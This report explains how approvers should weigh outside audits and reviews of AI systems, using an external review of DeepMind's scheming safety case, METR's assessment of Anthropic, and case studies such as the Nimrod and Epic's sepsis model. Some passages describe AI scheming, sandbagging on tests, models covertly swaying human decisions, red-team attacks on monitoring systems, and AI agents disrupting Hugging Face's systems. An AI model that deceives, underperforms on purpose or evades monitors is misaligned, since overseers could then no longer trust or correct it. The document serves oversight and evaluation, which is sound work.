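Legara advises boards to consider outside audits of AI systems with serious consequences for customers, employees or the public. She also points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for professional opinions on matters other than past financial figures. An opinion under the standard can give "reasonable" assurance, which is comparable to a financial audit, or "limited" assurance, which is closer to a lighter review. A director who receives an assurance report should check which kind it is, since "reasonable" doesn't sound like the stronger one.

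What an audit covers matters even more than who carries it out. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers only how an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the competence and rigour required of the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

Suppose the supplier of the city's assistant has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor found a written testing policy, a named manager responsible for it and a register of complaints. The auditor confirmed that staff had tested five recent releases as the policy required, but did not repeat any of the tests. The supplier's brochure describes its AI as "independently audited", and the city's director takes this to mean that an outsider has checked the assistant's answers. If the testing policy didn't mention languages, the assistant could be getting 7% of its answers to Portuguese speakers seriously wrong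 and the certificate would still be valid.

The director could avoid the mistake by asking exactly what the auditor examined. If it was the company, the city still needs test results. If it was version 2.4 of the assistant, the director can ask for the criteria and the error rate. The certificate can still help the director judge whether the supplier is likely to test the next version properly, which the city's own test of version 2.4 can't show.

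### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A review of a safety case should go further than a certificate, because the reviewers examine the argument that a particular system is safe. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Google DeepMind, 2025) contains such an argument for using the Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers describe how they looked for flaws in that argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

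The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield had helped develop for searching for defeaters. Each first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so the group would not settle too early on one view. They then checked the logic, traced ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases.

DeepMind's argument concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. It went roughly like this:

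1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. In tests, the model lacked sufficient stealth or sufficient awareness.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm.

The reviewers praised the case for making a clear claim that avoided the harder task of proving that the model had good aims. They found the structure clear and the tests thoughtful, and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They also considered the case unusually transparent about its dependence on those tests and about some of the ways its argument could fail.

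The main claim depended on the term "severe harm", which DeepMind had not defined. In another paper, DeepMind had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a threshold to continue, so they chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They also couldn't tell where DeepMind meant to use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams, or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The case also left unclear whether it covered only the model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. Without those details, nobody could judge how much damage a failure might do.

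The most serious objection was to the first step, which DeepMind based on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

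Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. CrowdStrike's is enough to contradict a premise that severe harm can't happen. If DeepMind replied that its controls are better than CrowdStrike's were, an outsider could not check, because DeepMind had not described them in enough detail. In DeepMind's own tests, models also swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which gives little support for relying on human oversight.

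The second step was stronger. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The review shows that an approver shouldn't have relied on DeepMind's published argument alone, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. DeepMind may also have held some of the missing information privately.

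Their review also came late. It appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case, whose conclusion DeepMind had expected to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. An approver deciding in the summer of 2025 could not have used the review.

### Documents to ask for

The reviewers list six supporting documents that developers should publish or share with reviewers. An approver can ask for the same documents. The third column shows what each might contain for the city's assistant.

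| Document | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | The model, its tools and the setting that the case covers | Version 2.4, its instructions and benefit rates, and the officers who take over difficult questions |
| Hazard log | Known hazards, with their causes, consequences and severity | A wrong refusal could leave a family unable to pay its rent |
| Risk targets | The highest tolerable probability of each harm | 3 serious errors in 1,000 answers |
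| Criticality classification | How serious a failure would be, and how rigorous the checks must therefore be | Strictest for home addresses, less strict for opening hours |
| Verification and validation plan | The test that supports each requirement, and the confidence needed | 1,000 randomly chosen questions, with a 95% upper bound |
| Residual risk assessment | The risk left after safeguards, compared with the target | Up to 72 errors in 1,000 for Portuguese speakers, so the target is not yet met |

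The reviewers also want developers to identify the weakest parts of their own argument and the changes that would invalidate it. A developer that can't publish a document should at least state that it exists, explain what it contributes, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

Asking for these documents early could save a lot of work. The reviewers noted many of their eventual objections as doubts on first reading. They say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case quickly and requested the missing information before going further. A generalist could notice that there is no hazard log, even without being able to repeat the reviewers' full analysis.

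### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had far more access when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to check each model before the next one arrives. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined test scores for unreleased models, data on training and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length.

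METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's benchmark scores alone had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of the current acceleration probably came from using AI in research.

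Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at two years of progress in one year, and planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring by that point.

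METR's figure of two is for October, so it doesn't by itself show that the August report was wrong. But METR also reviewed the public and private versions of that report alongside other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had also criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that that February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

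Readers can't check much of the November assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, includes the admission that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

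Redactions needn't have this effect. METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. At the top of the report, where even a hurried reader will see it, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

An approver should therefore give some of METR's conclusions more weight than others. The 1.9-fold rise in scores comes with a method and a margin of error that specialists can discuss. METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration rests largely on reasoning that Anthropic removed. That estimate may well be right, since METR saw the evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but readers have to take it on trust. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret some of the material, and their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned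 more.

### Who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Reuters, whose account appears in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, also saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

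Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek the right to approve the full text.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, at the highest level,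 has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions at the upper two levels, but evaluators can challenge them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Developers have serious reasons for wanting some control. An evaluator who works inside one company could carry its methods to a rival, and attackers could steal them from the evaluator. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026, although METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that revealing exactly what had sped up the company's research would help other companies go faster too, increasing the risks that worried METR. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's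 work harder to check.

McCandlish's argument is convincing for the methods behind the acceleration, but much less convincing for its size or for whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. However, the same data can reveal both kinds of information. A company also has an interest in calling information secret when it is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference. An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the published version record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any important disagreement. This seems better than letting the company decide, as long as the company doesn't also appoint the reviewer.

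Edits to an outside report can matter even when its conclusions stay the same, because an approver who reads only the summary depends heavily on its tone and emphasis. After AI agents disrupted the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the incident and removed non-public data. The outside researchers said their main conclusions were unchanged, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters.

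### What the law requires

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The AI laws in New York and California mainly require developers to make their own disclosures. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises both laws. An approver can learn from a published framework what a developer has promised to do, but not whether anyone outside the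 company has checked.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. This is a power to investigate, so an approver can't assume that the Commission has examined a model just because it is on sale in Europe.

The American laws apply to companies that develop the largest models, and wouldn't require an audit of a city's benefits assistant built on one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The agreement has no clear instructions for carrying them out. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation. For now, an approver usually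 has to ask how an outside check worked.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Whether to defer to a reviewer depends on the reviewer's access, competence, independence, scope and freedom to publish. Access largely determines how many faults the reviewer can find. Suppose a reviewer with full access passes 90% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones. A sound system is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsound one (0.9 ÷ 0.2). If a reviewer who sees only documents also passes 90% of sound systems but 70% of unsound ones, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and a pass should hardly change the approver's mind. These rates are invented, but access does matter in practice. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and later, with a colleague from another organisation, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities that a written description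 of the monitoring would probably not have revealed.

Auditors need skills that match the task. Legara warns that auditors' knowledge of AI is still uneven, so a respected accounting firm may not have anyone who can judge a language model. Reviewers of DeepMind's case who had more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more problems on first reading. Experiments on certification labels suggest that people's trust in the issuing body affects their response to a label, so a famous name may impress approvers more than it should. Instead of relying on the firm's name, an approver can ask who did the work and what similar systems they have examined.

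A reviewer's independence depends on more than whether it is paid. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The office arrangements are more alike than the balance of power, because a bank can't choose its regulator, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. This doesn't make METR's findings unreliable, and its criticism of two risk reports suggests that it is willing to displease Anthropic. An approver should still ask what a reviewer would lose by reporting bad news.

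An outside review has to cover the approver's own question. METR investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is almost no help in judging whether an assistant built on one of them gives correct advice on housing benefit. A supplier could truthfully tell the city that "independent experts have reviewed the model's developer" without making the director any better informed about the assistant.

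A favourable review is also weaker evidence when reviewers aren't free to publish, because the supplier can withhold unfavourable reports. Suppose the city's supplier commissions three reviewers, each of whom passes 90% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones, and shows the city only a favourable report. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, a sound system will get at least one pass 99.9% of the time, and an unsound one 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A favourable report is then only about twice as likely for a sound system as for an unsound one, compared with 4.5 times as likely with a single reviewer. The city should therefore ask how many reviews the supplier commissioned and require it to share all of them.

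When reviewers publish their reasons, a director needs less trust in them to accept their criticism than to accept their approval. A director can understand why the CrowdStrike accident contradicts DeepMind's premise without knowing anything about the reviewers' qualifications. Accepting a report of no serious problems takes much more trust, because the director can't see the faults the reviewer might have missed.

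A review that meets only some of the conditions can still support a narrower approval. If an auditor tested the city's assistant thoroughly in English but had no Portuguese speaker, the director could rely on the audit for English questions and keep sending Portuguese ones to an officer.

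## When has such evidence misled approvers, and when has it held up?

An independent adviser signed off the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft without reading the reports behind it. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators have documented this example and three others well enough to compare what approvers saw with what they needed to know. Only two of the four, a sepsis alert and a breast screening tool, involve AI.

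### The Nimrod safety case

The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet approved the safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

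At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the Nimrod safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately did not disclose this. One of these hazards was a fire caused by a hot air duct, according to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The ministry's team later rated that risk "Tolerable".

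Other parts of the case were wrong, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several of the errors. BAE's engineers counted on a fire detection and suppression system in the area around the duct, but the area had no fire detection or suppression. They wrote that the duct was in use only while the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. They also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the RAF had recorded about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, about 3,400 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce 30 leaks a year.

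On the day of the accident, fuel probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on the duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but there had been a warning when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was complete. BAE accepted responsibility for its failings and apologised.

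The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But engineers had modified it in about 1979 and again in about 1989, and both changes contributed to the fire. Part of its safety record therefore came from an earlier design, much as a test of version 3.1 of a triage tool is weak evidence of how version 3.3 will behave.

The most useful question would have been "How many hazards are still open, and could any of them destroy the aircraft?" A manager could have asked it without any engineering knowledge, and could also have shown the description of the duct to the crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, who had no part in writing the safety case.

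Haddon-Cave (2013) reports in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the government accepted almost all of the inquiry's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would have to show that they were controlling the risks instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. In its manual, the Authority still uses the old name and acknowledges that safety cases have too often been collections of evidence with no argument connecting it, so the reforms did not completely solve the problem.

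### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records and alerts staff when the risk is high. Each hospital or group of hospitals decided whether to use the model, and hundreds did. Nobody has published an account of how their leaders decided, so we don't know how much they relied on Epic's figures.

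Epic's information sheet gave an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

The figure depended on how Epic had defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics, which were also among the model's inputs. If a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics at two o'clock, and the patient's score jumped fifteen minutes later, the score would be right but the doctor would learn nothing from it.

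In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one used by Medicare, the US public health insurer, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
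|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Just 183 of the patients it flagged, about one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden these failures. The model classified about 80% of hospital stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

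Karandeep Singh, who led the research, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic replied that customers could find accuracy measurements and details of the model's training on its customer website (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). The study did not measure whether the missed cases or false alarms harmed anyone.

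A hospital leader could have exposed the gap by asking, "How accurate is the model before our doctors suspect sepsis?"

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

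False alarms are still common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The researchers also counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so the study can't show how the model performs on cases that doctors never treated. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

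### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, having delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, but its approval, like many AI approvals, depended on the assumption that a person would step in if the system failed.

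In their safety assessment, Boeing's engineers considered that MCAS might push the nose down by mistake. They did not rate this as catastrophic because they assumed, as official guidance allowed them to, that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a 2019 report on pilots' responses to multiple alerts. It found that Boeing had tested the unwanted movement in a simulator, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A real failure would also set off several other alarms, leaving the crew to work out which problem to deal with first. A congressional committee's final report in 2020 added that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.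 Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

A faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Boeing therefore had some basis for assuming that pilots could handle the fault, but that assumption was far too weak to be the main safeguard.

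The FAA had clearer evidence after the first crash. Its staff estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but still let the aircraft fly while Boeing changed the software. Giving approvers better information therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision.

Before certification, an official could have asked what an ordinary crew would see and hear if the sensor failed, and whether anyone had watched such a crew deal with it. The same questions apply to any AI system whose safety depends on a clinician or clerk noticing its mistakes.

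### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved a trial of AI-supported breast screening, which is much narrower than approving it for routine use. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI first scored the images for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist then read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores, with the AI's marks to help them.

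Health authorities could therefore see how radiologists performed with the tool on ordinary patients. Neither the sepsis model's information sheet nor Boeing's safety assessment had contained comparable evidence. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 for those without it, in groups of almost the same size. False alarms were about equally common, and the radiologists with AI did 44% less reading.

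These early results left out the cancers that both kinds of screening had missed. To count them, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues published the count in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Screening with AI had therefore caught

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

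of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. An approver can conclude that the AI-supported method probably misses no more cancers than the standard one, or at least not many more. The result does not establish that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%.

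Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case earlier treatment might help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Approvers should ask which explanation accounts for more of them, and later screening rounds will help to answer that. The trial also tested only one AI product in one part of Sweden, so other countries can't assume they would get the same results.

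In February 2025, the UK government chose to gather more evidence before adopting AI for routine screening and announced its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. The interval cancer results had not yet come out, so the decision doesn't show how officials judged those results.

### Evidence, communication and incentives

One way to classify these failures is by what the supplier already knew. If the approver would have decided differently after seeing all of it, communication failed. If nobody had the missing information, the evidence itself was inadequate.

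| Case | What approvers saw | What they did not see | Who already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | A safety case presented as finished | Open hazards; how crews used the duct | BAE; the crews |
| Sepsis model | An AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Accuracy before doctors act | Probably nobody, until outsiders measured it |
| 737 MAX | An assumption that pilots would respond in seconds | The slow response in the simulator; a test of the full sensor failure | Boeing knew the first; nobody had run the second |
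| Breast screening | A randomised comparison | Whether the extra cancers would have caused harm | Nobody yet |

The Nimrod failure was mostly due to poor communication, since a slide accurately listing the open hazards might have been enough to stop the sign-off. A clearer information sheet would have helped hospitals less, because they also needed a new test of the sepsis model. The 737 MAX approval suffered from both poor communication and inadequate testing.

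Incentives help explain why people left these gaps open. The part of the ministry that supported the Nimrod was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new that pilots would have to learn. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which may have made early-warning tools such as the sepsis model attractive, but no study has tested this.

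The Swedish researchers also had an incentive to find a positive result, since positive results help careers. But they had to assign women at random and count the interval cancers whatever the result. This left them less room to choose favourable evidence, and the first three cases had no comparable safeguard.

These four cases can't show how often approvers are misled. Three of them are well known because something went wrong, and successful safety cases rarely lead to inquiries. There is also no comparison group, and if aircraft that never crashed had just as many open hazards in their safety cases, the Nimrod's 40% would be a poor warning sign. The questions suggested here benefit from hindsight, because an approver in 2004 would have had to pick the right one from dozens. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) uses the sepsis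 model as one of three cases and also presents them as illustrations, not a typical sample.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair count by combining outside tests of five Epic models. Three did worse than Epic had reported, including the original sepsis model, which had a combined AUC of 0.65. A fourth, which predicts missed appointments, scored 0.62 against Epic's reported 0.77, though Epic had given no margin of error. The fifth, which predicts when patients will deteriorate, scored 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80.

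That count covers one company and only the models that outsiders chose to test. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) reviewed 275 publications on AI in health care and found that outside validation was uncommon. For many of these tools, nobody has yet run the test that would show whether the evidence misled the people who approved them.
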